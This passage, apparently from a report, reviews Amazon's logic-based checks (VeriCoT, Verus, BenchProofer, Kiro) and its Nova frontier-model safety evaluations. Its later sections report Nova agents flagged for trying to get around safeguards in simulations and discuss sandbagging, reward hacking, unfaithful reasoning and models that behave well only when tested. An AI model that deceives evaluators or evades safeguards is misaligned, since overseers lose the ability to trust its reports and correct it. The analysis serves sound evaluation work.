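How well Greenlight handles all this in practice isn't known yet. Most of the companies that AWS lists as customers are planning to use it or trying it out, and Dickson cautions that a commitment to use it doesn't prove that it works in production. Bellamkonda asks what happens when an agent attempts something that nobody has written a rule for. Denial by default blocks the action if the company has never approved the tool. Within an approved tool, the outcome depends on how broad the permit rule is. Bellamkonda also notes that AWS has published no terms for exporting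 rules, so a company that has spent months refining them can't be sure of taking them to another vendor.

Dickson advises companies to run new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, and to give each rule a named owner, as they would for firewall rules. Dickson would also keep a person involved in any irreversible action until the company has some trust in the rules. The shop could start by letting the agent issue refunds in store credit, which the shop can cancel later, while staff handle payments to bank accounts.

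## Using logic to check generated code and model reasoning

Amazon's researchers have built logical checks for programs and written reasoning, and they have used some of the results to train language models. A gateway can stop a coding agent from opening a file, but it can't verify that the agent's code is correct, and it doesn't check the reasoning behind the agent's tool calls.

### Checking an argument step by step

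Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can contain a mistake even when the answer is right. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks whether each step follows from what came before. Feng did the work as an intern at AWS, which employs the other researchers.

In their example, a document grants a benefit to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. The chain has four steps:

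1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Therefore, Charlie qualifies in 2023.

VeriCoT has a language model translate each step into a formula. Unlike ARc's rules, these formulas can contain "for every" and "there is". An SMT solver then checks the formula against the statements VeriCoT has already accepted. The step passes if those statements entail it and fails if they contradict it. If they do neither, a language model looks for missing premises in the question, the document or common sense, and the solver checks whether the step follows with those premises added.

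Step 1 comes straight from the question. Step 2 needs a premise from common sense, that nobody's age is more than the current year minus their birth year:

∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

This means Charlie was at most 18 in 2023. Step 3 follows from the document, because anyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. Step 4 follows from the other three.

Feng and colleagues write that if step 2 had said "at most 15", VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. By their definitions, it should instead report the step as ungrounded, meaning that no acceptable premise supports it. The premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which allows Charlie to be 15. The step fails either way, but a model trying to correct itself would get different feedback.

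Passing VeriCoT's check proves that the formulas for all the steps follow from a consistent set of premises. With ARc, a company can vet the rules in advance, but VeriCoT relies on premises that a language model picks out during the check. Another language model can judge these premises, and in Feng and colleagues' tests it accepted between 84% and 96% of them, depending on the dataset and on whether they came from the text or from common sense. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that the premises or the original reasoning are correct.

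They tested it on 400 puzzles from ProofWriter (short sets of invented facts and rules), 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ, and 367 tax law questions from LegalBench. The language model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. The last row of the table follows from the other three.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers among chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
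| Correct answers among all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers among chains that failed | 61% | 80% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues call a pass "a strong predictor of final answer correctness". That is true for ProofWriter, but on BioASQ the chains that failed had correct answers almost as often as those that passed. On LegalBench only about 56 chains passed, and with about four fewer correct answers their accuracy would have matched the overall average. ProofWriter probably suits the method best because its uniform sentences are easy to translate into logic. Even there, the pass rate fell to 3.3% when VeriCoT didn't look for missing premises, so most chains rely on premises they don't state.

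When a chain fails, VeriCoT can give the model the formulas, premises and errors and prompt it to revise the chain. This raised the pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but overall accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on BioASQ and LegalBench and fell by nearly two on ProofWriter. Assuming the revisions didn't change the ProofWriter chains that had already passed, about 78% of the newly passing chains had correct answers, compared with 94% of those that passed the first time.

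### Does a valid chain show how the model got its answer?

One ProofWriter puzzle is whether a mouse visits a rabbit. The model correctly answered yes, but its chain included the claim that the mouse, which eats the tiger, is the only animal that eats another. In the puzzle, the rabbit also eats the dog. VeriCoT rejected the step with the false claim. The model then wrote a new chain without it, and that chain passed with the same answer. The new chain is a better argument, but it can't be a record of how the model first reached its answer, because the model wrote it afterwards.

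The first chain might not show how the model reached its answer either. A model could guess that Charlie qualifies and then write four valid steps to justify the guess, and VeriCoT would give the same result as if the model had worked through them. VeriCoT also found the premise about ages through its own search, so the model may never have used it. To test whether the model depends on its chain, a researcher would have to alter the chain, for example by changing Charlie's birth year in the first step to 1995, and let the model continue. If the model still concluded that Charlie qualifies, it would probably not be relying on what it had written.

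This matters more to alignment researchers who read chains of thought to learn what a model is trying to do. It doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to know whether Charlie qualifies, since a sound argument supports its conclusion however its author found it.

Revision can also remove useful information. In answering one tax question, the model mentioned that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT couldn't translate a mere possibility into logic, so the model dropped the step and the revised reasoning passed the check. The answer didn't depend on that remark, but a lawyer might have found it useful.

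### What a proof about a program establishes

With code, it makes no difference how the model arrived at the text, because the computer runs the text itself. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023), in *Verus*, describe a tool that checks programs in the language Rust. A developer might write this specification for a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```
fn larger(a: u64, b: u64) -> (m: u64)
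    ensures m >= a, m >= b
```

The second line requires the result m to be at least as large as both inputs. VMware explains that Verus uses solvers to check that the code will meet its specification in every possible execution, so it doesn't need to add runtime checks. But this specification is too weak, because a function that always returns the largest 64-bit number would also pass. The developer has to add that m must equal a or b.

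In *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, Parno (2026) writes that Amazon uses Verus for critical code. One example is the Nitro Isolation Engine, a hypervisor (software that keeps virtual machines on the same computer apart). AWS used Verus and another tool, Iris, to prove that the engine's locks, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once, are correct. AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine* describes proofs about what the engine's functions do, written in a different system, Isabelle.

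Lean, which Amazon also uses for its model of Cedar, can express a much wider range of mathematics. With Lean, a person or a language model writes the proof. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, AWS lists proofs about privacy software, the compiler for its AI chips and how its Aurora database repairs stored data. A scientist used a language model for the Aurora proof, which took a fraction of the time it would have taken by hand. Language models are well suited to this work because Lean rejects any proof that contains a mistake.

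Lean can't reject a specification for being too weak, however. Cook told Computer Weekly that proof "gives certainty that a system cannot misbehave", but the weak specification for `larger` shows that this covers only the misbehaviour somebody thought to rule out. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their argument is consistent with what Amazon's own researchers found when they asked a language model to write specifications.

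Logic can also find bugs without proving a whole program correct. Project C2, which AWS announced on 30 November 2026, combines language models with automated reasoning to do this. Brooker (2026), in *Project C2*, reports more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects. Many of these bugs depend on the order in which parts of a system act. When three machines use the Paxos protocol to agree on a value, they can process one round in more than 90,000 orders, so testing easily misses an order that fails. Lagonsin (2026), in *AWS launches Project C2 to spot rare software bugs*, reports that AWS is offering the service to a limited number of customers and using it on its own databases and storage.

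Project C2 concerns the reliability of ordinary software, not the conduct of a model. Brooker says these bugs aren't the kind that attackers use to break into systems, though some could take a system offline. Finding 800 bugs doesn't show that none are left, but a proof can rule out a particular kind of bug. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

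### Turning test suites into proofs

Researchers usually judge coding agents by tests. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark, contains 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and an agent solves a problem if its fix passes hidden tests. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) announced an open-source tool that turns such test suites into verification tasks. The tool also needs a known correct fix for each problem.

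*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) explains how BenchProofer works through the example of a bug that cut off part of a histogram. The program had calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification for the repaired code requires the limits to enclose every point and each of the four sides to touch one. Without the second condition, an enormous and nearly empty plot would satisfy the specification.

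BenchProofer builds a task in five steps:

1. An agent writes a specification from the problem report, the correct fix and the tests.
2. It translates the correct code and the buggy code into a language that a verifier can handle.
3. For each existing function that the new code calls but doesn't change, it writes an axiom, an assumption about what that function does. Software tries to refute the axiom by running the real function on many inputs.
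4. The verifier must accept the correct code and reject the buggy code. It must also reject most versions of the correct code with one small deliberate error.
5. Language models look for counterexamples, and software compares the translated code with the real code on at least 100,000 inputs.

The method produced verified versions of all 500 problems. On a second benchmark with larger problems, it succeeded with all three verifiers on 242 of 266. Most of the other 24 only involved renaming or moving code, which left nothing for a specification to describe.

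A pass proves that the translated code meets its specification for every input the specification allows, provided the axioms are true. The proof doesn't cover the Python fix itself. Only tests and language models' judgments link the fix to the translated code, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their guarantee is not a proof.

They then gave the 500 problems to a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The figures for formal specifications are averages over the three verifiers.

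| What the agent had | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The problem report and the code | 85.0% |
| The same, plus a verifier, and it had to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The same as the first row, plus the places to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 95.1% |

The verifier did not help an agent that had to write its own specification. The agent did much better with a correct specification, but BenchProofer had written that specification while able to see the correct fix. The gain probably comes mostly from knowing exactly what the fix has to do. A structured specification in English raised the share further, to 97.8%.

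The English version did worse on a stricter check. Language models wrote new tests to find inputs on which the agent's fix behaved differently from the known fix, and only 80.0% of the problems still counted as solved. With formal specifications, 94.2% still counted as solved after a check by the verifier. The comparison isn't quite fair, because fixes in the English group had to match the known fix on every input the new tests tried, while the others had to match only what the specification covers.

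Ma and colleagues' statement that a quarter of the fixes that pass the tests are flawed is based on the same kind of audit. The audit reduced the unaided agent's success rate from 85.0% to 58.2% of all problems, overturning nearly a third of the fixes that had passed. This is good evidence that the original tests were weak. But the audit used extra tests rather than proofs, and some of the differences it found may be reasonable choices that the problem report left open.

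Ma and colleagues also had the model write specifications from the problem report and the code alone. Only 56% passed a review by three language models. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of them, was covering only part of the required behaviour. The verifier can't detect this, just as a consistency check can't detect a paragraph missing from a policy model.

### Looking for contradictions before there is any code

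Kiro, AWS's coding tool, turns a developer's request into written requirements, then a design, a list of tasks and finally code. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS Kiro accelerates software development by proving code correctness* (2026), AWS added a step on 12 May 2026 that uses logic to check the requirements before Kiro moves on to the design.

Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains that a language model first rewrites vague requirements so that each one names a condition and an observable result. The model then translates each requirement into logic several times. If a requirement says to "remove the record", some translations may mean erasing the record, while others mean hiding it from users and keeping it for auditors.

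A solver groups the translations that mean the same thing, and Kiro measures how much they disagree with a quantity called semantic entropy. In the standard formula, where pᵢ is the share of translations in group i, it is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Ten translations that all agree have an entropy of 0. A nine-to-one split gives 0.47, an even split between two meanings gives 1, and ten different meanings give 3.3. When the entropy is low, Kiro uses the most common translation. When it is moderate, Kiro asks the developer to choose between the two most common meanings. When it is high, Kiro discards the translations, and somebody has to reword the requirement.

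The solver then looks for conflicts. Kiro gives the example of a shop with five requirements:

- R1: When a customer submits an order and the goods are in stock, fulfil it.
- R2: When a customer submits an order and the goods are not in stock, put it on backorder.
- R3: Never put an order on backorder.
- R4: When a customer cancels an order, refund it.
- R5: Do not fulfil an order that is cancelled and refunded.

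A careful reader would notice that R2 and R3 conflict whenever the goods are out of stock. It is easier to miss that no program can obey all five requirements when a customer resubmits an order after cancelling it and getting a refund. If the goods are in stock, R1 requires the shop to fulfil the order and R5 forbids it. If they aren't, R2 and R3 conflict again. As with Ryanair's refund rules, the conflict appears only in particular situations, which the solver has to search for. The solver also reports situations that no rule covers, and the developer decides whether each gap is intentional.

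A clean result means that the solver found no conflicts or gaps in the translated requirements. It doesn't show that the code will follow them, or that they are what the developer wanted. Developers can save time by letting a language model answer Kiro's questions, but this defeats much of the purpose, because only the developer knows what they meant. The solver can also raise false alarms when the translation leaves out common knowledge, such as that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it. The Kiro team says this missing knowledge is the area with the most room for improvement, and gives no figures for how many real mistakes the analysis finds.

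The solving itself is no longer much of an obstacle. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that cvc5, an open-source solver that Amazon uses for Kiro, ARc and access policies, handles about a billion calls a day.

### Training a model on what passes

Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT's verdicts to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained it to imitate about 1,200 Claude-written reasoning chains that had passed the check, and compared this with training on randomly chosen chains. They then added preference training on about 900 pairs of chains, one passing and one failing in each pair, to make the model more likely to produce the passing kind.

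| Training | ProofWriter: correct answers | ProofWriter: chains that passed | BioASQ: correct answers | BioASQ: chains that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 21.8% | 77.4% | 22.8% |
| Random chains | 47.3% | 24.6% | 78.5% | 22.9% |
| Chains that passed | 51.1% | 23.2% | 79.7% | 22.9% |
| Chains that passed, then preference training | 51.8% | 27.8% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

Training a model on reasoning chains that had passed VeriCoT's checks gave slightly better answers than training it on randomly chosen chains, perhaps because more of the passing chains ended in correct answers. It didn't make the model's own chains pass more often than training on random chains did. Preference training made them pass more often but hardly changed the number of correct answers. VeriCoT is most useful for training where nobody has an answer key, since it doesn't need one.

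Lean can provide a stricter training signal because it rejects proofs that merely sound convincing. Cook and Bice told Computer Weekly that generating Lean proofs has been a key method for training models that make fewer errors. But if a model also chooses the statements it proves, it could learn to choose easy ones, so the trainers have to control the specification.

This kind of training changes the model itself, unlike ARc and AWS Greenlight, but it doesn't prove anything about the trained network. After preference training, 72% of Qwen's ProofWriter chains failed VeriCoT's check, and the only way to know whether a new chain passes is to check it. To prove a property of the network, someone would have to define "acceptable" output precisely, then show that the network's billions of weights produce it for every possible input.

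Of all these proofs, the ones about the compiler for Amazon's AI chips deal most directly with the neural network. A compiler translates a model's calculations into instructions for the chip, and proving it correct shows that the chip will carry out the same calculations. A correct compiler will therefore also preserve any deceptive behavior the model has learned.

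## How Amazon tests the safety of its Nova models

Amazon trains its own language models to behave well, puts filters around them and tests the result. Its evidence that they are safe is therefore a set of measurements rather than a proof, and it covers only selected prompts and tasks.

Most of these models belong to a family called Nova. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) describes the first generation, including Nova Pro and the cheaper Lite and Micro. Amazon then released a larger model, Nova Premier, followed by the Nova 2 generation in December 2025. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Amazon was retiring most of the family, including Premier, to concentrate on a single frontier model, one that can compete with the most capable models. The newest Nova model appears to be Nova 2.5 Sonic, a voice model that LLM Reference's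 *Nova Models by Amazon Web Services (AWS) AI* dates to October 2026.

Amazon publishes technical reports on Nova that double as model cards, which summarize what a model does and how its developer built and tested it. The report on Nova Premier describes a model that takes in text, images and video and can help train smaller models. The report on Nova 2 describes models with a reasoning time that users can control. Both abstracts mention "integrated safety measures", which describes Amazon's process rather than a result. The *Nova 2 Lite* page in AWS's user guide lists the model's intended uses and refers readers to a separate service card for its development and performance.

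The most detailed evidence on severe risks comes from Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Premier, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the smaller Nova 2 Lite. No similar paper on a later Nova model appears to be public.

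### How Amazon trains and filters the models

In *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI*, Amazon says it uses two standard training methods to meet objectives such as safety, fairness, truthfulness and privacy. The first, supervised fine-tuning, uses examples of prompts paired with good responses. If a prompt asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, the paired response might be a polite refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights to make that response more likely.

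The second method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the usual version, a second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r that predicts these choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

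These scores only estimate what people would prefer, and the estimate may be poor for prompts unlike those in the training data. People also judge a response without knowing why the model produced it. A model that is honest only when somebody is likely to check will therefore get high scores for its honest answers during training, just as a consistently honest model will.

Amazon adds filters because training doesn't always work. An input filter can block or rewrite a harmful prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter can do the same to the response. According to Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, the company also removes some dangerous material from the training data and trains its models to stay safe if a malicious customer retrains them. Red teams from Amazon and outside firms look for weaknesses in these protections by deliberately trying to make the models misbehave.

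### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon published the framework in 2025 as part of the AI summit in Paris. It covers three critical capabilities, abilities that could cause severe harm to the public, and sets a threshold for each:

| Area | A model crosses the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Instruct a non-expert, at an expert's level, so that they can reliably produce and deploy such a weapon |
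| Cyberattacks | Enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks that exploit them |
| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks |

In the first two areas, the model must provide "material uplift", or help beyond what people can get from public research and existing tools such as internet search.

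These thresholds aren't precise enough for a solver to use as specifications. Amazon doesn't say how often a non-expert has to succeed for "reliably" to apply, or how much help counts as "material", so people have to look at the test results and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Cook's view that the definition of good and bad behaviour is a specification therefore doesn't describe how Amazon judges its own models.

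Amazon commits to two kinds of evaluation before release. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do in a dangerous area. If the model reaches a threshold, a safeguards evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and other protections keep people from using that ability. The distinction matters because a model that has refused every request so far for instructions on making a nerve agent could still be tricked into giving them later, unless it lacks the ability to produce them.

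When a model crosses a threshold, the evaluation team must tell the senior vice president in charge of developing it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Amazon's senior leaders then approve the safeguards and review how well they work before making "a go/no-go decision". They can still release a model with a critical capability if they consider the safeguards adequate, and they don't need approval from anyone outside Amazon. Amazon also promises to publish information about the evaluation when it launches a frontier model.

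Amazon committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. Krishna and colleagues still cited the 2025 version in January 2026, and Amazon doesn't appear to have published a revision since. It promised to update the text only "as necessary", so it may have reviewed the thresholds and left them unchanged.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Amazon begins with benchmarks that a computer can score. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. ProtocolQA has 108 laboratory procedures, each with an error for the model to correct. BioLP-Bench also tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, but the model has to write its own answer, which a language model grades. The Virology Capabilities Test tests how well a model can help with difficult virology experiments. All the scores in the table come from the evaluation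 of Nova 2 Lite, which reports the model's best result across its three levels of reasoning.

| Benchmark | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

The models hardly differ in their knowledge of biology, but Premier and Lite are much better than Pro at finding what went wrong in an experiment. On the virology test, both newer models scored above the 22.1% average of expert virologists with internet access. The July 2025 evaluation of Premier didn't include this test.

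These benchmarks use written questions, and answering them is far easier than growing a virus. They are still relevant because the threshold concerns a non-expert who gets help from the model, and such a person would benefit most from an adviser who can explain why an experiment failed. Neither evaluation gives a score on any of the benchmarks at which Amazon would consider the threshold crossed.

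Amazon also hired an outside evaluator, Nemesys Insights, to test Premier. Nemesys gave the model 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts "blind-scored" each response, presumably without knowing the others' scores or the model's identity. Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 65% (78 prompts) directly.

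The experts had marked 44 of those 78 prompts as ones the model definitely should not answer. Krishna and colleagues put the failure rate at 61%, which implies 72 such prompts in all. With a sample that small, the rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 72%. The direct answers were accurate (8.7 out of 10 on average) but less complete (6.6), and they scored 4.2 on a danger scale where lower is safer.

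Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that is "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. This finding supports Amazon's conclusion that the model was below that threshold. It is much weaker evidence that Premier was safe, because its refusals failed on most of the prompts where the experts considered them essential.

Amazon's framework defines an uplift study as one that measures how much better people do at a task with the model than another group does without it. The Nemesys test of Premier also didn't meet this definition, because experts graded answers, no one attempted a task, and there was no comparison group. The test had no prompts about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the published evidence on Premier in those areas is limited to benchmarks, and none of the four benchmarks tests nuclear weapons design.

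Nemesys tested Nova 2 Lite in an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. It found that the model was below the threshold overall, but gave "a meaningful performance uplift in the radiological domain". Lite improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. In response, Amazon extended its filters and increased its monitoring of related topics.

Such studies are meant to find unwelcome results, and Amazon deserves credit for finding and publishing this one. But Krishna and colleagues give no success rates, and they don't report whether Nemesys repeated the study with the new filters. The word "overall" is also a little odd, because a model that enabled a non-expert to build and use a radiological weapon would cross the threshold whatever it did in the other three areas. Better planning falls short of that, but the paper doesn't give the numbers needed to tell how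 far short.

The study's size is also less reassuring if Nemesys divided the 800 participants among the four kinds of weapon. With eight equal groups, one with the model and one without it for each kind, each group would have 100 people. If 20% succeeded without the model and 30% with it, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The same difference between two groups of 400 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Nemesys may have used another design, but without knowing it, a reader can't tell how large an effect the study could have missed in chemistry or biology.

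### Cyberattacks

Both evaluations used 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a program or decrypt a file to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Premier answered more questions about computer security correctly than Pro, but was no better at finding flags. It completed a simple task without help. It recognised that a program was compressed with a common tool, unpacked it and ran it to reveal the flag.

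On harder tasks, the model often described an attack correctly and then stopped. In one task, it planned to bypass a restriction on how a Python program loads data, but Amazon's content filters cut it off before it wrote the final code. It also left several attacks on encryption unfinished. Krishna and colleagues think this probably reflects the model's safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge".

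If they are right, the low score isn't good evidence that Premier lacked the ability to finish the attacks, and someone who got past the filters and refusals might have got further. The test can't show whether they are right, because it measured the model and its safeguards together. Under the framework, the maximal capability evaluation should come first, and Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its answers to an international questionnaire, also describes testing Nova with "maximal capability assessments". For that, Amazon would need to switch off the filters and, ideally, use a version of the model trained not to refuse.

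Amazon's security staff then tried to get Premier to help write malware that antivirus software wouldn't detect. They also gave it old versions of open-source programs to see whether it could find flaws that the developers had since fixed. The staff concluded that Premier met the safety requirements, and Krishna and colleagues praise its "capable guardrails", so this is again a conclusion about safeguards. Krishna and colleagues don't say how many attempts the staff made or how many of the flaws Premier found.

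Nova 2 Lite scored above 85% on two sets of questions about security. With guidance, it did 7.5% better than Pro on the capture-the-flag challenges, or three more challenges out of 40 if the figure means percentage points. Most of the improvement was on easy ones. In one challenge, the encryption key used a single prime number instead of the product of two, which makes the secret key easy to calculate. Lite wrote a program that decrypted the message. In another, it identified the flaw and the exact location in memory that an attacker would have to change, but didn't produce a working attack.

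Krishna and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that Nova's capabilities "naturally align with legitimate security education". A simpler explanation is that Lite could do the easy tasks but not the hard ones. Beginners' exercises are both easier and more educational than real attacks, so an unskilled attacker with bad intentions would have scored much the same.

Amazon then ran more realistic tests on Hack The Box, a service that provides whole networks for people to practise attacking. Lite first worked alone, then received extra information where it had failed, and finally assisted a person. Amazon found that Lite improved attacks on cloud systems only marginally, within 10% of what people achieved without it, and concluded that Lite was below the threshold.

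Krishna and colleagues describe the threshold inconsistently. In one place, they define it as enabling a non-expert to discover and exploit valuable vulnerabilities, but the conclusion of the same section mentions moderately skilled people. The framework also refers to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. The difference may be a slip, but a model that turned computer science students into dangerous attackers and was no use to complete beginners would cross the framework's threshold and not the non-expert one. In both papers, Amazon did the cyber evaluation itself and credits no outside evaluator for it.

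### Automated AI research

Amazon tested Nova models on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks that a model works on alone. In one task, the model has to repair a language model whose embedding layer, the part that converts words into numbers, contains wrong values. Nova Premier deduced the broken model's dimensions from error messages, but then submitted a file that the scoring program couldn't load. Nova Lite tried to copy replacement values from a smaller model, but this failed because the two embedding layers had different sizes.

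Another task is to build a language model from only a few permitted operations. Premier produced one that ran, with about the same error as the model it started from. Lite tried several designs but missed the requirement to train the result. Lite did better on a third task, speeding up a training program without changing the trained model, and eventually found a valid solution by trial and error.

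METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that also gave Amazon feedback on the framework, reviewed both evaluations. For Premier, METR examined the records of six tasks, rescored the submissions by hand, and found that each one either didn't work or was clearly worse than the reference solution. It judged that better prompts or some extra training probably wouldn't change the conclusion that Premier was below the threshold. METR reached the same conclusion about Lite, relying mainly on results Amazon shared.

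Both conclusions seem right, partly because the threshold is so high. A model has to replace human researchers and automate their work fully. If a model did 90% of the work in almost no time and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about ten times as fast. On a literal reading, the model still wouldn't have crossed the threshold, and this part of the framework wouldn't require Amazon to add safeguards.

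METR also asked how long Amazon might use Lite internally before releasing it. The question is sensible because a model that could speed up dangerous research could do so inside the company even if Amazon never released it to customers.

### Looking for deception and sabotage

Only the Premier evaluation includes a test of how a model behaves when it could break the rules. In each of 100 simulations, one AI agent generated a scenario, and several copies of Premier cooperated or competed to reach a research goal with realistic tools. Other language models then checked each copy's behaviour for unsafe tool use, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for the simulation's rules, and rated it from −2 (clearly unsafe) to +2 (clearly safe).

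| | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flagged for review | 17.4% | 32.2% |
| Scenarios with a flag | 33% | 56% |

The judges flagged Premier, Amazon's more capable model, nearly twice as often as the less capable one. Krishna and colleagues suggest that Premier can manage more complex interactions and is therefore more likely to do something "nuanced" that the judges flag, which may be part of the explanation. They add that, on review, none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold.

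This last statement is less informative than it appears, because the threshold for this area is the ability to fully automate AI research. An agent that ignored every safeguard in every scenario still wouldn't cross it unless it could also replace the researchers. Because the framework sets limits only on capabilities and the simulation measures how a model tends to behave, no simulation result could by itself have stopped the release. Krishna and colleagues don't say how many of the flags people considered justified, or give an example of what the flagged agents did.

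METR searched the logs for early signs of sabotage, strategic deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and found none. But Amazon's filters were running during the simulations, and METR recommended repeating some simulations without them to rule out sandbagging, in which a model appears less capable than it is.

The Lite evaluation mentions multi-agent stress tests in its introduction but contains no results from one. METR's statement about Lite doesn't cover deception or sabotage. METR says Amazon gave it information to help rule out severe under-elicitation, which is a failure to bring out what the model can do. This partly addresses METR's earlier concern. Krishna and colleagues don't report whether Amazon repeated the Premier simulations without filters.

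Neither evaluation describes a test of whether the model can recognise that it is being tested or whether it conceals goals. This limits what the other results can show, because a model that behaved well only in tests would pass them, and METR would have found nothing suspicious in its logs. Evaluators could give a model the same choice in two scenarios, one that looks like an evaluation and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare its behaviour. A large difference would be a clear warning, though the comparison wouldn't settle the question.

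The missing simulation matters more for Lite than for a plain chatbot, because a customised version of Lite runs Nova Act, Amazon's service for agents that operate websites. Krishna and colleagues describe their results as "indicative" of that version too. This seems a fair assumption about its knowledge of chemistry, but the customisation may well have changed how it acts when clicking buttons on its own, which is the behaviour a tester would want to check.

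### What logic contributes to a release

Under the framework, Amazon evaluates models with benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies. Amazon doesn't list automated reasoning among these methods or among the safety measures for a model that crosses a threshold, and neither of the two evaluations mentions it. Amazon therefore relies on the kind of testing that AWS contrasts with proof when it sells ARc to decide whether its own models are safe enough to release.

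This makes sense because a solver can compare a refund with a $500 limit, but nobody knows how to write a formula that is true exactly when a paragraph gives a stranger useful help with a weapon. Logic could still be useful for some smaller jobs. For example, Amazon could write some of the rules for the agent simulations in Cedar and have a program identify every tool call that breaks them. For those rules, an exact count would replace the judges' opinions, and the judges could concentrate on behaviour that is harder to define.

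Automated reasoning may also help indirectly by protecting the model's weights. Someone who stole them could remove the safety training and run the model without filters. Amazon trains and runs its frontier models on computers built on its Nitro system, and AWS has proved properties of one Nitro component, the Isolation Engine. The framework's description of these computers doesn't mention those proofs, which concern the separation of virtual machines. Even where the proofs apply, they make theft harder but provide no evidence about the model itself.

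### Ergo and the problem of open weights

Much of this protection doesn't apply to Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. Ergo is a model for programming and long tasks, and it isn't part of the Nova family (Amazon, 2026, *Introducing Amazon Ergo*). It has open weights, so anyone can download it. According to Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, the licence lets organisations run, modify and redistribute it free of charge, subject to an acceptable use policy.

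Because Ergo's weights are open, an attacker doesn't need to steal them, and Amazon's filters don't run on other people's computers. The policy forbids some uses but can't physically prevent them. The remaining safeguard is the model's own training, which a user can try to undo with more training. For an open model, the maximal capability evaluation therefore matters much more than the safeguards evaluation, and testers need to assess what Ergo could do after a determined person had retrained it.

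The results for Nova 2 Lite are of little use in answering this, because Lite often needed guidance to finish a security exercise, while Amazon advertises Ergo as able to carry out long, multi-step tasks on its own. The comparison table in the announcement covers programming, science, machine learning and professional work, but not biological, chemical or offensive cyber capabilities. The test most relevant to the framework's thresholds is FrontierML, a machine learning benchmark on which Ergo scored 24.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5. This suggests that Ergo is well behind the leading models at AI research, and so probably far from automating it.

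Amazon has committed to publishing safety results at launch for all the frontier models it develops. The case for publishing them is stronger when Amazon can't withdraw a model after releasing it. After Nemesys found that Nova 2 Lite helped people plan radiological attacks, Amazon could change the filters for every customer at once. If someone finds the same problem in Ergo, Amazon can change the filters only for the copies on its own servers.

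## What Amazon publishes on AI safety and what it leaves out

Amazon markets logical checks as AI safety, but much of its published safety work consists of tests and attacks rather than proofs. It has also published at least one solid piece of alignment research, though research on whether a model has hidden goals or deceives people is hard to find among its papers.

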